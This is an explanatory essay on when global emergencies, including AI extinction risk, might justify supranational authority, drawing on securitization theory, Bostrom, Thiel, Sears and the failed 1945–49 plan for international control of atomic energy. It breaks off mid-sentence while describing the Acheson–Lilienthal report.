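# Emergencies and global governance: which threats can justify supranational control, and whether AI extinction risk is one of them

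## What counts as an emergency and what counts as supranational control

Supranational control is authority above the state that can bind a government to individual decisions it has not approved. Governments seldom accept such control, and people who want them to usually point to a danger too widespread and too near for states to handle separately. Scientists and officials made this argument about the atomic bomb after 1945, and others have since made it about climate change, terrorism and pandemics. Most recently, people have made it about extinction risk from AI, the possibility that AI systems, through loss of control or misuse, cause the death of all humans. This is one kind of existential risk, a term that also covers a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects.

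The argument claims both that the danger would justify an authority over states and that it would lead states to accept one. People often confuse these claims, but either can be true while the other is false.

### How a problem becomes an emergency

Emergency framing means presenting a problem as a grave danger that calls for immediate measures ordinary politics would not allow. The best-known account comes from the Copenhagen School, a group of scholars around Barry Buzan and Ole Wæver at the Copenhagen Peace Research Institute. In a 1998 book, Buzan, Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out a theory of securitization, the process by which an audience comes to accept that an issue threatens survival and so warrants exceptional measures.

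Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) sets out the parts of the process with reference to the book. A speaker, usually someone with standing such as a minister, declares that something faces a threat to its existence. This "referent object" needs a recognised claim to survival. It is often the state, but it can be an industry, a national identity or an ecosystem. The speaker asks for measures outside the normal rules, such as war or the suspension of civil rights. Then an audience has to agree. Until it does, the speaker has only made what Buzan and his co-authors call a securitizing move, and such moves often fail.

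This draws on an idea from the philosophy of language, that some utterances are acts. A person who promises or names a ship changes something by speaking. Wæver's 1995 essay *Securitization and Desecuritization* treats the word "security" the same way. An official who utters it claims a right to use whatever means are necessary. Wæver thought this was mostly bad, because power holders can always use the word to gain control of an issue, and he advised "less security, more politics". His main example was Eastern Europe in the Cold War, where governments treated almost any contact between their citizens and the West as a threat to the survival of the system. Invoking security stopped working there in 1989, which he attributed to the elites themselves no longer believing in it.

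If a danger becomes an emergency when people accept it as one, then its size does not settle whether it becomes one. Traffic kills far more people each year than terrorism does, as Critical Legal Thinking points out, yet governments treat road deaths as routine and have fought wars over terrorism. People also accept weak claims. *‘Securitization’ revisited*, a review of the research by Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka, begins with George W. Bush's success in persuading most Americans that Saddam Hussein held usable weapons of mass destruction, when Iraq had no stockpile of them.

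The Iraq war also shows that "the audience" is too simple a phrase. Tony Blair, the British prime minister, failed to win over the public but went to war anyway because Parliament voted for it. Balzacq and colleagues call the people whose agreement gives the speaker power to act the "enabling audience". In Blair's case, this was Parliament. For supranational control, it is other governments, which are much harder to persuade. In February 2003 the United States presented its evidence on Iraq to the UN Security Council, but the Council never authorised the invasion.

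The theory is weakest on how to tell whether an audience has accepted a claim. Buzan and his co-authors required only that the claim gain enough "resonance" to make emergency measures possible, and Balzacq and colleagues object that nobody can measure resonance. One proposed sign is a change in policy, but policies change by degrees. Acceptance is even harder to judge when the thing to protect is humanity as a whole, a case Buzan and Wæver later called macrosecuritization. They conceded that the audience for such a claim may be impossible to identify. What governments sign, fund and obey is a rough test of acceptance, but probably the best one available.

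Declaring an emergency may also strengthen states instead of creating an authority over them. Wæver argued that the concept of security still carries its history of states defending themselves, so calling a problem a security threat hands it to the state. He therefore doubted that environmental damage should be treated as a security issue, since it is mostly unintended and no enemy is behind it. Some later critics answer that the climate is in such dire condition that only securitization will mobilise the resources it needs. Even if they are right, those resources might not go to an international body. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, a 2026 study of AI policy in the United States, the European Union and China, offers a parallel. It describes governments that talk about threats in similar ways but govern AI differently, and it argues that securitization theory explains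 how AI reached the security agenda much better than it explains what each government then did.

### Degrees of authority above the state

GIGA (2017), a German research institute, defines political authority as the power to make collectively binding decisions, meaning decisions that people ought to obey. Much international cooperation involves no authority in this sense. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change gives advice by reporting on the science, but it cannot issue orders. The International Competition Network goes a little further by helping national competition agencies coordinate. They use it to agree on common practices, which each agency remains free to ignore.

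A treaty binds only the states that consent to it. The United States, Russia and China never joined the 1997 convention against anti-personnel landmines, so it does not bind them. States can also withdraw their consent, and Finland gave notice in 2025 that it was leaving the convention.

A government is under supranational control when it must accept decisions it did not agree to. In September 2015, European Union ministers voted to distribute 120,000 asylum seekers among the member states, under a treaty clause written for emergencies. Hungary, Slovakia, the Czech Republic and Romania voted against the decision but were still bound by it, because they had agreed years earlier to treaties that allow majority votes. The European Court of Justice upheld the decision in 2017. Being legally binding did not guarantee compliance, however. Hungary took in nobody under the scheme, and in 2020 the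 court ruled that Hungary, Poland and the Czech Republic had broken EU law.

In *Delegation and pooling*, Hooghe and Marks (2014) distinguish two ways governments can give up control. Pooling means giving up the national veto and deciding by some form of majority vote. Delegation means handing tasks to an independent body such as a secretariat or a court. An organisation can have a strong secretariat while every member keeps its veto, so the secretariat's strength is a poor guide to whether a reluctant state can block a decision.

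In a stronger form of control, an international body owns a technology or is the only one allowed to operate it. Euratom, the European atomic energy community, is a mild example. Under its 1957 founding treaty, it legally owns the enriched uranium and plutonium in its members' civil industry, although the operators keep the right to use them. No global body has ever had a true monopoly over a dangerous technology.

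World government, a single authority with power to enforce its rules on every state, is at the far end. It has arguably never existed either, but the idea is very old. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* (2006) traces it through Dante, who argued in the fourteenth century that two equal rulers in conflict need a third party with jurisdiction over both. Thomas Hobbes argued that individuals need a sovereign to escape the misery of life without one, but he did not extend the argument to states. He thought a state without a superior can still protect its subjects' livelihoods, so the misery that drives individuals into a state does not arise between states in the same way. The dispute over emergencies is more or less about whether some modern dangers have made Hobbes wrong about this.

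A powerful state can also govern across borders without any of these institutions, by applying its own rules abroad. In 1945, an American court held that US competition law could apply to agreements made by foreign companies in other countries if those agreements were meant to affect American imports and did so. The ruling gave no international body any power, but foreign companies had to take account of a law their own governments had never accepted.

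### Justifying control and causing it

A real and grave danger is not enough to justify exceptional measures. The political theorist Rita Floyd, who adapted just war thinking to emergencies, gives the fullest account of what else is required. Her theory, as she summarises it in *Symposium introduction*, requires an objective threat to the survival or essential character of something worth protecting, and the probability must be high enough. Those who act must sincerely intend to protect what is threatened. The expected good must exceed the expected harm, and the measures must have a better chance of success than less harmful alternatives. Once under way, the measures should do as little harm as possible and respect certain human rights.

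Floyd wrote these tests for emergency measures in general. Applied to supranational control, they favour the least authority that can deal with the threat. If advice is enough, a treaty is excessive, and if a treaty among willing states is enough, nobody has shown a need to bind the unwilling. Judging proportionality also means counting the dangers of the authority itself, including those of creating it. Immanuel Kant feared that a universal monarchy would become a "soulless despotism" and then collapse into anarchy. Jean-Jacques Rousseau, commenting on a plan for a European federation, thought that only a revolution could create it, and that this might do "more harm in the moment than it would guard against for ages".

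Floyd's *When Is Securitization Morally Required?* distinguishes permissible exceptional measures from obligatory ones. They are permissible when the evidence suggests that they are the best option. In her view, they become obligatory only after milder options have been tried at least once and have failed, because trying them is normally how one learns that they don't work. She allows an exception when trying milder options first would leave it too late to act. For example, a government under attack by ballistic missiles has no time for diplomacy and should shoot the missiles down if it can. Much of the argument over AI and other new technologies is about whether they resemble the missile case, and reasonable people can interpret the same evidence differently.

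Floyd's theory raises two problems for a permanent global authority. First, she holds that emergency measures must stop when the threat has gone. An international institution built for an emergency may have no such end date, so its defenders must either show that the danger persists or argue separately for keeping the institution. Second, she leaves out the traditional requirement of legitimate authority, since in her theory actors other than states can respond to emergencies. That omission matters a great deal for control over states, because the dispute is about who may command whom. Floyd also concedes in her book, in a passage that the criminologist Ian Loader quotes in the same symposium, that no real case may ever have met her theory's standard.

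Floyd stresses that even when a threat is real, treating it as an emergency remains a political choice, so none of this predicts what governments will do. The best evidence that needing supranational authority does not create it comes from international law. By the early 2010s, many international lawyers argued that requiring state consent hindered solutions to global problems, and they expected a turn to majority decisions. In *The Decay of Consent*, Krisch (2014) looked for this change in competition law, climate change and the financing of terrorism. He found that international law had stayed largely consensual, while informal arrangements and unilateral action by powerful states had grown alongside it, often with a marked hierarchy. Three areas chosen for close study are a small sample, but the case for common rules was strong in each, and the pressure for them mostly led to action outside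 the formal institutions.

Authority also grows without any emergency. International organisations gained formal authority in the decades after the Cold War, according to GIGA, and Hooghe and Marks explain delegation largely by the effort of getting many governments to cooperate on many subjects. So not every kind of supranational control requires an emergency. A narrower and more plausible claim is that an emergency is necessary for control over weapons, or over a technology that states believe their survival depends on.

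### Six questions to ask of any threat

Six questions help to show whether a threat could justify supranational control and whether states might accept it.

1. Does the harm cross borders? Fallout from the Chernobyl reactor in 1986 led Britain to restrict sales of sheep from Welsh farms, whereas a collapsing mine kills people in one country, whose government can regulate mines by itself.
2. Does delay close off the remedy? A slight push can turn an asteroid aside decades before it would strike, and the same push in the final week achieves nothing.
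3. Are the powerful exposed? Malaria kills around 600,000 people a year, most of them young children in Africa, and the leaders of rich countries run almost no risk of catching it at home.
4. Can one holdout defeat the rest? A holdout is a state or company that stays outside an agreement or breaks it, and while smallpox still circulated in even one country, the others could not safely stop vaccinating.
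5. Is the evidence accepted? The American case on Iraqi weapons persuaded most Americans and did not persuade the Security Council.
6. Is there something that can be controlled? A nuclear bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which inspectors can weigh and seal, but nobody can seal a rumour, however much harm it does.

The questions about borders, delay and holdouts matter mainly for whether supranational control is justified, because each concerns a weaker measure that might be enough. If the harm stays within one country, national law can deal with it. If there is time, governments can try a voluntary agreement first. If willing governments can succeed without the holdouts, they don't need power over them.

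Whether a threat exposes the powerful affects the feasibility of supranational control, not its justification. A child's death from malaria matters as much as anyone's, but the governments with the most money and influence have less self-interest in preventing it. Feasibility also depends on whether governments accept the evidence, which is easy to confuse with how good the evidence is. The quality of the evidence affects justification, so control can be justified but not feasible when governments reject strong evidence.

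An authority with nothing to inspect or restrict would fail Floyd's test because it has little chance of success, and negotiators would struggle to write down what states were agreeing to. Holdouts also affect both the case for control and the difficulty of obtaining it. If a single holdout can bring the harm on everyone, which economists call a weakest-link problem, a treaty among the willing cannot work, and the case for binding every state is at its strongest. Such control is also unusually hard to obtain, because every state that could cause the harm has to agree, including the least willing.

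## The argument that only a shared emergency can create global authority

People who want a global authority and people who dread one often agree about how it could arise. Ronald Reagan, no friend of world government, told the UN General Assembly in 1987 that the world's differences would quickly vanish if it faced an alien threat. The reasoning behind remarks like his runs roughly as follows:

1. States guard their sovereignty and will not accept an authority above them without a very strong reason.
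2. The ordinary benefits of cooperation, such as more trade or cleaner rivers, are not a strong enough reason.
3. A danger that is both global and urgent can be one.
4. So anyone who wants states to accept a global authority needs such a danger.

The argument concerns only what moves governments to act, so people who fully accept it can respond in opposite ways. Someone who wants a global authority will look for a serious enough danger and try to make governments recognize it, while someone who fears a global authority will become suspicious of anyone who talks about such dangers.

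The argument is too strong as it stands. Ordinary benefits have sometimes persuaded states to give up substantial control. In 1986 the members of the European Community agreed to give up their vetoes over most single-market rules, mainly for the sake of trade. Under the rules of the World Trade Organization, which opened in 1995, a ruling against a country takes effect unless every member objects, including the country that won. That commitment proved fragile. The United States blocked the appointment of appeal judges, so since 2019 a losing country has been able to stall a ruling by appealing to a court that lacks the judges to hear the case. The premise about ordinary benefits is easier to defend if it covers only weapons and technologies vital to a state's survival.

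The conclusion also covers only authority that states accept, since a conqueror could impose global authority without an emergency. The word "can" makes the third premise a weak claim, which could be true even if most global and urgent dangers produced no authority.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), by Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, makes the best-known case that some dangers would justify global authority. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, where nobody can put a ball back once it is drawn. Most balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Bostrom thinks it is luck that nobody has drawn one yet.

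Bostrom's main illustration is a world in which anyone can set off a nuclear bomb without uranium or plutonium, using a battery, a piece of metal and two sheets of glass. A government that learned of this could ban nuclear physics, but students thrown out of their courses would work out why. It could confiscate glass and batteries, but some people would hide them. He expects many cities would be destroyed by extortionists, nihilists and people who just wanted to see what would happen.

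Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world sufficiently leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three features. States can't reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that almost everyone condemns. The world has no reliable way to solve coordination problems between states, especially where national security is at stake. And people's motives vary widely, so that a few people, whom Bostrom calls "the apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even if it badly harmed them too.

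His threshold for devastation is well below extinction. The death of 15% of the world's population would count, as would a fall of more than half in world GDP lasting over a decade. He reasons that people who value living in a sovereign state might still prefer a world government to a nuclear holocaust, so the danger needn't threaten everyone's life to outweigh their objections.

Bostrom distinguishes four ways in which a world could be vulnerable:

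- In "easy nukes" (Type-1), mass destruction becomes so easy that the few people who want it can bring it about. The technology has to make moderate harm extremely easy or extreme harm moderately easy.
- In "safe first strike" (Type-2a), powerful actors, usually states, have both the means to devastate civilization and an incentive to use them. Bostrom imagines a Cold War in which missile submarines were easy to track, so neither side could count on being able to retaliate and each had reason to attack first.
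- In "worse global warming" (Type-2b), no single actor can do much harm, but a great many have an incentive to do a little. He imagines a climate so sensitive that ordinary emissions would warm the planet by 15 or 20 degrees.
- In "surprising strangelets" (Type-0), a technology carries a hidden risk, and even careful, well-coordinated people go ahead because they have miscalculated. He takes the name from a hypothetical physics experiment that turns the planet into an exotic form of matter.

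Miscalculation on this scale is plausible. Scientists predicted that the American Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954 would yield about 6 megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one of the two forms of lithium in the bomb would not contribute.

Bostrom considers four remedies. He thinks stopping all technological development is unrealistic and would itself be a catastrophe, although slowing some dangerous research may make sense. Changing people's motives helps little against "easy nukes", because one remaining fanatic may be enough to cause a catastrophe. He guesses that halving the number of fanatics might cut the risk by only 5% or 10%. The other two remedies are policing within states and governance between them.

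The policing would have to stop almost every attempt before it succeeded. Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, software watches the recordings, and officers step in when they see something suspicious. He calculates that it would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1% of world GDP. But surveillance at home would not stop two governments from attacking each other, and it might make their wars worse by strengthening states. He therefore proposes a different remedy for "safe first strike", an international body that could order all states to dismantle their nuclear weapons and could inspect them as intrusively as necessary. Some dangers would require both domestic surveillance and international control. If a single misuse of a biological technique could kill billions of people, one country that refused to police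 its laboratories would put all the others at risk.

Bostrom's argument is conditional, though readers often take it as a plea for a world surveillance state. In the comments on *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader objects that Bostrom calls mass surveillance necessary only in the case of an extreme biological danger. This slightly understates his claim, since his paper also says that a general ability to cope with black balls of the "easy nukes" kind would need it. He treats the vulnerable world hypothesis as an open question, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He concludes that the hypothesis is a reason for stronger policing and global governance, roughly in proportion to its probability. He gives no overall verdict on these measures because he leaves most of the arguments against them for others to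 weigh.

He is also less sure that danger will move governments than the argument's premises imply. He expects strong public support for drastic measures after a few great cities are destroyed, but thinks the will to act may never appear without such visible evidence. The Cold War discourages him because everyone accepted that the danger of nuclear war was real, yet after decades of effort the superpowers had disarmed only to a limited extent. Negotiations can take many years, and a new biological technique might leave only days to respond. He therefore argues for building some of the capacity before the emergency is visible, but on the argument's premises, that is when states have the least reason to agree.

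### Fear of Armageddon as a route to world government

Peter Thiel, the investor who co-founded PayPal and Palantir, accepts much the same argument but fears the outcome. In a two-part interview with the Hoover Institution in October 2024, he listed nuclear war, engineered pathogens, AI weapons and environmental damage as existential risks and said there was some truth to all of them. He then added totalitarian world government to the list, arguing that it would be irreversible and that it is the implicit solution to all the other risks.

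Thiel makes the point through the Antichrist, who in Christian tradition is a final tyrant ruling the world before its end. He draws on a tale published in 1900 by the Russian philosopher Vladimir Solovyov and on *Lord of the World*, a novel written a few years later by the English priest Robert Hugh Benson. In both, a charismatic man comes to rule the world, but neither book explains convincingly how he does it. He gives hypnotic speeches that nobody can remember, and people submit. Thiel calls this a "plot hole" in the second part of the Hoover Institution interview. Writers of that period could not imagine weapons capable of ending the world, but after 1945 everyone could. Thiel's explanation is therefore that "the Antichrist takes over by talking about Armageddon". He says an offer of peace and safety is worth far more now, when the alternative is the destruction of everything, than it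 would have been in 1750.

Thiel uses Bostrom as his example of the thinking he fears. He says a world government would have to monitor every keystroke to stop anyone from programming a dangerous AI. He also says Bostrom's solution includes forcing people not to hold views that are too diverse. This is unfair to Bostrom, who discusses changing people's motives but finds that it would offer very partial protection at best.

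Thiel gave private lectures in San Francisco in autumn 2025, and recordings of them reached the press. In them he suggested that a modern Antichrist would be someone who wanted to stop science, and he named the climate campaigner Greta Thunberg and the AI critic Eliezer Yudkowsky as examples. The fullest written version of the argument is *Voyages to the End of the World*, an essay that Thiel and Sam Wolfe wrote that October for the American religious magazine *First Things*. They illustrate it with *Watchmen*, a 1980s comic in which a billionaire stages a fake alien invasion that kills millions of people in New York. The Americans and Soviets believe the invasion is real and form a world government to protect the planet.

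The argument's premises should include the comic's point that a false danger can have the same political effect as a real one if people believe in it, as with Iraq's supposed weapons. An advocate of global authority therefore has a motive to exaggerate, and suspicion is reasonable. This doesn't mean that any particular danger is invented, and Thiel does not say that it is.

First Things published a second essay, *The Pope and the Antichrist*, in July 2026, after Thiel had lectured on the subject in Rome. It argues mainly that Pope Benedict XVI secretly believed he was living in the end times. In passing, it lists climate change, AI, demographic collapse and nuclear weapons as existential dangers that young people fear, and mentions the "totalitarian peace and safety" that comes before the end.

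All the dangers Thiel names are catastrophes for whole societies. He does not contrast them with labour harms such as sweatshops in either essay or in the interview's discussion of the Antichrist, but the contrast follows from his reasoning. Sweatshops could not frighten governments into accepting a world state, so on his account they would not help someone who wanted one.

Thiel has spent years backing AI companies, as IBTimes UK's *Peter Thiel Warns AI Could 'Summon the Antichrist'* points out. Fortune (2026) objects that his Antichrist, an administrator who uses existential risk to justify sweeping regulation, looks exactly like the people who want to regulate him. The July essay contains very little about regulation, so Fortune is inferring this from his views. His financial interest is a good reason to check the argument carefully, but it doesn't make the argument false, any more than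 Robert Oppenheimer's support for world government made him wrong about the bomb.

The historical record is a bigger problem for Thiel. The fear he thinks could bring a world state to power has existed for about eighty years. It was intense during the Cuban missile crisis and again in the early 1980s, yet no world state emerged. Thiel partly credits Cold War anti-communism, which he thinks held back a communist world state. He may be right, but that would mean rivalry between great powers can overcome the fear of Armageddon, which would make his mechanism much weaker than it looks.

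### One holdout among ten

Bostrom and Thiel both discuss dangers to the whole world, but such dangers differ in how much harm one country can do by refusing to cooperate.

Suppose ten companies are developing a dangerous technology, and each has a 1% chance per year of causing a global catastrophe, independently of the others. The chance that all ten get through a year safely is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90.4%, so the yearly risk is about 9.6%. If a treaty stops nine of them, the risk falls to 1% a year, but the chance of a catastrophe over fifty years is still 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%.

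Now suppose that ten equal polluters share a lake and nine of them stop. This removes about nine-tenths of the yearly danger, just as stopping nine of ten AI developers does. But the last developer can still cause the whole catastrophe on any given day, while the last polluter can do only a small part of the original damage, or all of it only very slowly, so the others have time to respond.

Assuming that all ten developers are equally dangerous probably overstates how much a partial treaty would help, because careful companies are more likely to sign. Suppose nine careful developers each carry a yearly risk of 0.5% and one reckless developer carries 5%. Their combined risk is about 9.2% a year, close to the first example. A treaty that stopped only the nine careful developers would leave a risk of 5% a year, or about 92% over fifty years.

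Other changes to the assumptions strengthen the case for the treaty. In a note on the race to build superintelligent AI, Bostrom suggests that much of the risk may come from haste, because a leading developer may have to choose between launching an unsafe system and losing its lead to someone more reckless. A single remaining developer could slow down, and its own risk would fall. More developers raise the risk even if all of them mean well because, as Bostrom points out, when many people can each take an action independently, the chance that at least one will take it approaches certainty as their number grows.

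So a danger can be global without justifying supranational control. If many contributors each add to the harm, a treaty among the largest can remove most of it, even if a few stay outside. Bostrom accepts this for individual polluters, since authorities can hold them to account afterwards and tolerate some who escape. He still wants an institution that could compel states to do their share, because governments may leave the costly work to others. That is a real problem, but trade penalties or payments might solve it. Even a weakest-link problem justifies binding every state only in the activity that causes the harm.

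### Why states respond to shared dangers with rivalry

While the arithmetic bears on when such control would be justified, the Canadian political scientist Nathan Sears studied why states so rarely act to protect humanity. The memorial page *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)* reproduces the abstract of his dissertation, which offers a theory of "macrosecuritization failure". He uses the term for cases in which someone with standing warns of a threat to all of humanity and proposes extraordinary action, but states do too little to remove the danger.

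Sears looked at ten attempts since the 1940s. Four had at least some success: those on the spread of nuclear weapons, biological weapons, nuclear winter and the hole in the ozone layer. The attempts to put atomic energy under international control in the 1940s and to prohibit nuclear weapons outright failed. He also counts those on global warming, the later "climate emergency", biodiversity loss and AI as failures. He examined three attempts in detail: atomic energy from 1942 to 1946, the Biological Weapons Convention from 1968 to 1972, and AI from 2014.

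Sears found that the outcome depended mainly on whether the great powers reached a consensus or treated one another as rivals. Their leaders can see the technology itself as a danger to humanity, which calls for mutual restraint, or they can see an enemy who gets the technology first as a danger to the nation, which calls for getting ahead. He names three conditions that influence which view prevails: how stable the balance of power is, how strong the domestic groups on each side are and what they want, and what political leaders believe about the threat. Macrosecuritization fails when these conditions favour the second view and leaders fear the enemy more than the shared danger.

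Bostrom's paper contains a good example, although he uses it for another purpose. Leo Szilard and Albert Einstein warned Franklin Roosevelt about nuclear fission and persuaded him to take an extraordinary danger seriously. His government responded by building the bomb. Many of the scientists who joined the project feared that Germany would build one first, and they kept working after Germany's defeat.

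Arguments about AI also appeal to fear of a rival. According to Catholic Outlook's *Peter Thiel’s antichrists, Pope Leo, and the new arms race*, Thiel said at the Aspen Ideas Festival in July 2026 that Pope Leo XIV was indirectly working for the Chinese Communists, because his calls to regulate AI would slow the United States down. Thiel warns that fear will produce a world state, but here he was appealing to the fear of a rival, which according to Sears usually prevents one.

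Sears's explanation is convincing but limited, because consensus among the great powers comes close to being the success it is supposed to explain. If the powers that hold the weapons agree that humanity is in danger and that this matters more than their rivalry, they have already overcome most of the obstacles to an agreement. The three background conditions are more informative, though three detailed cases can't show how much each condition matters. The successes he identifies are also modest. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then secretly built the largest germ-weapons programme in history, and the treaty provided no inspectors who could have found it.

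Other researchers explain the failures differently. Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024) argue in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats* that policy makers tend to "eternalize" existential threats, even though a warning of such a threat implies that humanity's time may run out. This would help explain why decades of warnings about nuclear weapons and the climate have not had the intended effect. *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026), published in the *European Journal of International Relations*, uses the atomic bomb as a cautionary example of how states adopt a dangerous technology and then cannot give it up. Both ideas are compatible with Sears's. A state that has armed itself against a rival has a reason to think of the danger as permanent, and soon has an industry and a military doctrine that depend on the weapon.

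If Sears is right, advocates of global authority should have worked on relations between the great powers before raising alarm about a shared danger. *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security* (Lewis-Jones, 2025) builds on Sears's work and argues that protecting humanity from nuclear war chiefly requires better relations between the great powers and a move towards "common security". On this view, making the danger sound more frightening will not help much while each government fears its rival more. It may even make things worse, because no government wants to leave a technology that could end the world to its enemies.

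### Objections to the argument and replies to them

Critics of the argument often reply that a world state may be as bad as the emergency it is meant to address. A tyrant or a fanatical movement could take control of it, and there would be no other country for people to flee to, or to defeat the regime as the Allies defeated Nazi Germany. Bostrom accepts much of this. He warns that a world government with a bad enough ideology might never permit the experiments that could show a better way, and that surveillance could help despots suppress rebellion.

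Defenders can answer that extinction is irreversible too, so the comparison depends on how likely each outcome is, and nobody knows how to estimate either with confidence. Their better answer is to propose narrower powers. The vulnerable world hypothesis supports only the ability to prevent the very worst outcomes, and an inspectorate that could enter enrichment plants but had no army and no say over taxes, schools or newspapers would be of little use to a tyrant. This answer doesn't justify the High-tech Panopticon, which would watch everyone all the time. Bostrom suggests that a surveillance project begun in calm times, with safeguards, might prevent a cruder one begun in a panic. But he also admits that a system built for emergencies gives its owners a means of oppression they could switch on at any time.

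A related objection is that the process of creating such an authority could do damage. *Democratising Risk*, a 2021 paper by Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, draws attention to response risk, the danger created by what people do about a threat. Governments may abuse emergency powers, for instance, or build something worse than the thing they feared. The Manhattan Project is an example, since it began partly as a defence against a German bomb and ended with nuclear weapons in the world. But it was a national response, so response risk counts against leaving the matter to separate states as well as against a global authority. Advocates of a global authority still have to compare the danger with the institution that frightened governments would probably build, rather than with an ideal one.

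People who claim to speak for humanity may also be serving particular interests. In *Existential security*, a reply to Sears's earlier work, Hobson and Corry (2023) ask whether a security policy for all of humanity would protect people or extend the reach of those who already have power. The German jurist Carl Schmitt made a similar point in the 1930s, adapting an old saying to warn that whoever invokes humanity wants to cheat. The suspicion is plausible, since Bostrom notes that, as far as his hypothesis is concerned, one superpower dominant enough to impose a solution on everyone else would in theory suffice. Many governments would see that as little different from conquest.

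A natural way to test this suspicion is to look at which states the rules bind. A scheme that lets the strongest states keep a technology and forbids it to everyone else deserves the suspicion, but one that starts by inspecting the strongest states' own facilities is harder to dismiss. In another paper, Sears defines a great power as a state that could by itself threaten humanity's existence, and he finds three: the United States, Russia and China. His work suggests that if these states are the source of the danger, a policy truly meant to protect humanity would restrict them most.

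Thiel's choice between Antichrist and Armageddon seems to omit the partial measures governments have taken to limit nuclear weapons. *Nuclear One-Worldisms, Planetary Vulnerability* (2024), a book chapter on attempts to reorder world politics after the bomb, describes a long series of them. Governments banned certain nuclear tests and agreed to keep nuclear weapons out of orbit, Antarctica and the seabed. The United States and the Soviet Union then negotiated limits on their arsenals. None of these measures required a world state, and humanity has so far survived.

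Thiel wants a third way. He dislikes the slogan "One world or none", from a 1946 film about the atomic bomb, because it allows only those two outcomes. He prefers his own version because both its options are plainly bad, which pushes people to look for another. In the Hoover Institution interview he recommends trade treaties, provided that sceptics of free trade negotiate them. But he has little to say about arms control, and when he and Wolfe return to the subject in First Things, they put their hope in miracles, new technologies and "strange new possibilities". The Association of Catholics in Ireland's *Desacralize the katechon, do not create empires*, a Christian critique of Schmitt, is more concrete. It argues that nations can unite and loosen their hold on sovereignty without forming a centralised world state.

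The partial treaties of the 1960s and 1970s left most of the danger in place. The superpowers still had about 70,000 warheads between them in 1986. The treaties also dealt with weapons that only a few governments could build, so agreement among them covered most of the problem. A technique that thousands of laboratories could use would be much harder to control by treaty, even if every government signed.

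## Atomic weapons and the failed plan for international control, 1945–1949

Between the world wars, some people proposed international control of aviation. Scientists working on the atomic bomb made a similar argument for the bomb before it was finished. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr took the idea to Winston Churchill and Franklin Roosevelt in 1944, a year before the first test. He warned Roosevelt of an arms race and urged him to tell the Soviet Union about the project and open talks on international control (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021, *International Control of Powerful Technology*). Neither leader took his advice.

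In June 1945 a group of project scientists in Chicago, led by the physicist James Franck, sent the government a report, which the Federation of American Scientists reproduces as *The "Franck Report"*. They argued that American industry could build more and better bombs than anyone else, but that a lead in numbers would not protect the country from a sudden attack. They also advised against using the bomb on Japan without warning. In a passage quoted by the Carnegie Endowment (2005), they wrote that if a country secretly prepared such a weapon and suddenly released it, the world would find it hard to trust that country when it proposed abolishing the weapon. They wanted the bomb demonstrated to representatives of the United Nations, but the government bombed two Japanese cities without a demonstration.

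### The scientists' campaign

After Hiroshima, atomic scientists campaigned publicly for international control. In March 1946 their new federation published *One World or None*, a book of essays by Einstein, Bohr, Oppenheimer and others. In it the physicist Philip Morrison, who had inspected the ruins of Hiroshima, described what the same bomb would do to Manhattan. Later that year Einstein became chairman of the Emergency Committee of Atomic Scientists, which raised money for the campaign. The scientists used fear deliberately. Harold Urey, a Nobel laureate in chemistry who joined the committee, had told readers of *Collier's* magazine in January, "I write this to frighten you."

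Einstein and Urey thought only a world government could prevent atomic war, while Oppenheimer worked on a plan for an international authority that would control only atomic energy.

Many Americans seemed willing to go as far as Einstein. In August 1946 Gallup asked whether the United Nations should become a world government with power to control the armed forces of all nations, including those of the United States. About 54% said yes and 24% said no. By 1949 around a hundred members of the House of Representatives had sponsored a resolution to make world federation an aim of American foreign policy. But just after Hiroshima, more than 70% of Americans had told Gallup that their country should keep control of the bomb rather than hand it to the UN Security Council. People may have changed their minds in a year, but more likely many of them liked the idea of a world authority and had not thought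 much about what their own country would have to give up.

The historian Paul Boyer thought the campaign of fear partly backfired. Frightened people could conclude that the world needed a common authority, or that the United States needed more bombs than anyone else, and the second conclusion became much easier to accept as relations with the Soviet Union worsened. According to the historian Barton Bernstein, whom Zaidi and Dafoe quote, the scientists also put more effort in 1946 into keeping domestic atomic energy out of military hands than into examining the plans for international control.

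Governments took the idea of international control of atomic weapons seriously. In November 1945 the leaders of the United States, Britain and Canada called for it, and in January 1946 the UN General Assembly's first resolution set up an Atomic Energy Commission, with Soviet support. No other weapon attracted proposals like these in the 1940s. Zaidi and Dafoe attribute this openness partly to the recent war, which had left people feeling that ordinary politics had failed.

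### The Acheson–Lilienthal report

The American government now needed a plan to put before the commission. A committee under Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, asked five consultants to write one. David Lilienthal, the head of a large public power company, chaired the group, and Oppenheimer was its only nuclear physicist. They visited the bomb plants, worked on almost nothing else for seven weeks, and finished in March 1946.

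Barnard, Oppenheimer and three colleagues started with the obvious idea of outlawing atomic weapons and sending inspectors to check that everyone complied. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946) explains why all five gave it up. One difficulty was that making fuel for a power station and making explosive for a bomb involve many of the same steps. An inspector at a lawful plant would have to work out what its owners meant to do with the product, and until the owners acted, the only safeguard was their promise not to make a bomb.

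Inspection also posed serious practical difficulties. One plant of the type that separated uranium for bombs would need about 300 inspectors, who would have to check people as well as instruments, and somebody would have to keep track of where scientists worked. Able engineers would not want a job looking for other people's bad faith. Inspectors who did no research of their own would soon fall behind and would not recognise a factory built on an unfamiliar principle. But the consultants' main objection to relying on inspection was the rivalry between nations. They argued that as long as nations ran the dangerous plants, each would suspect the others of cheating and so have a reason to cheat first, and that even ingenious inspection methods could not solve this problem.

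So they proposed to take those plants away from nations. An Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations would have a monopoly of four activities:

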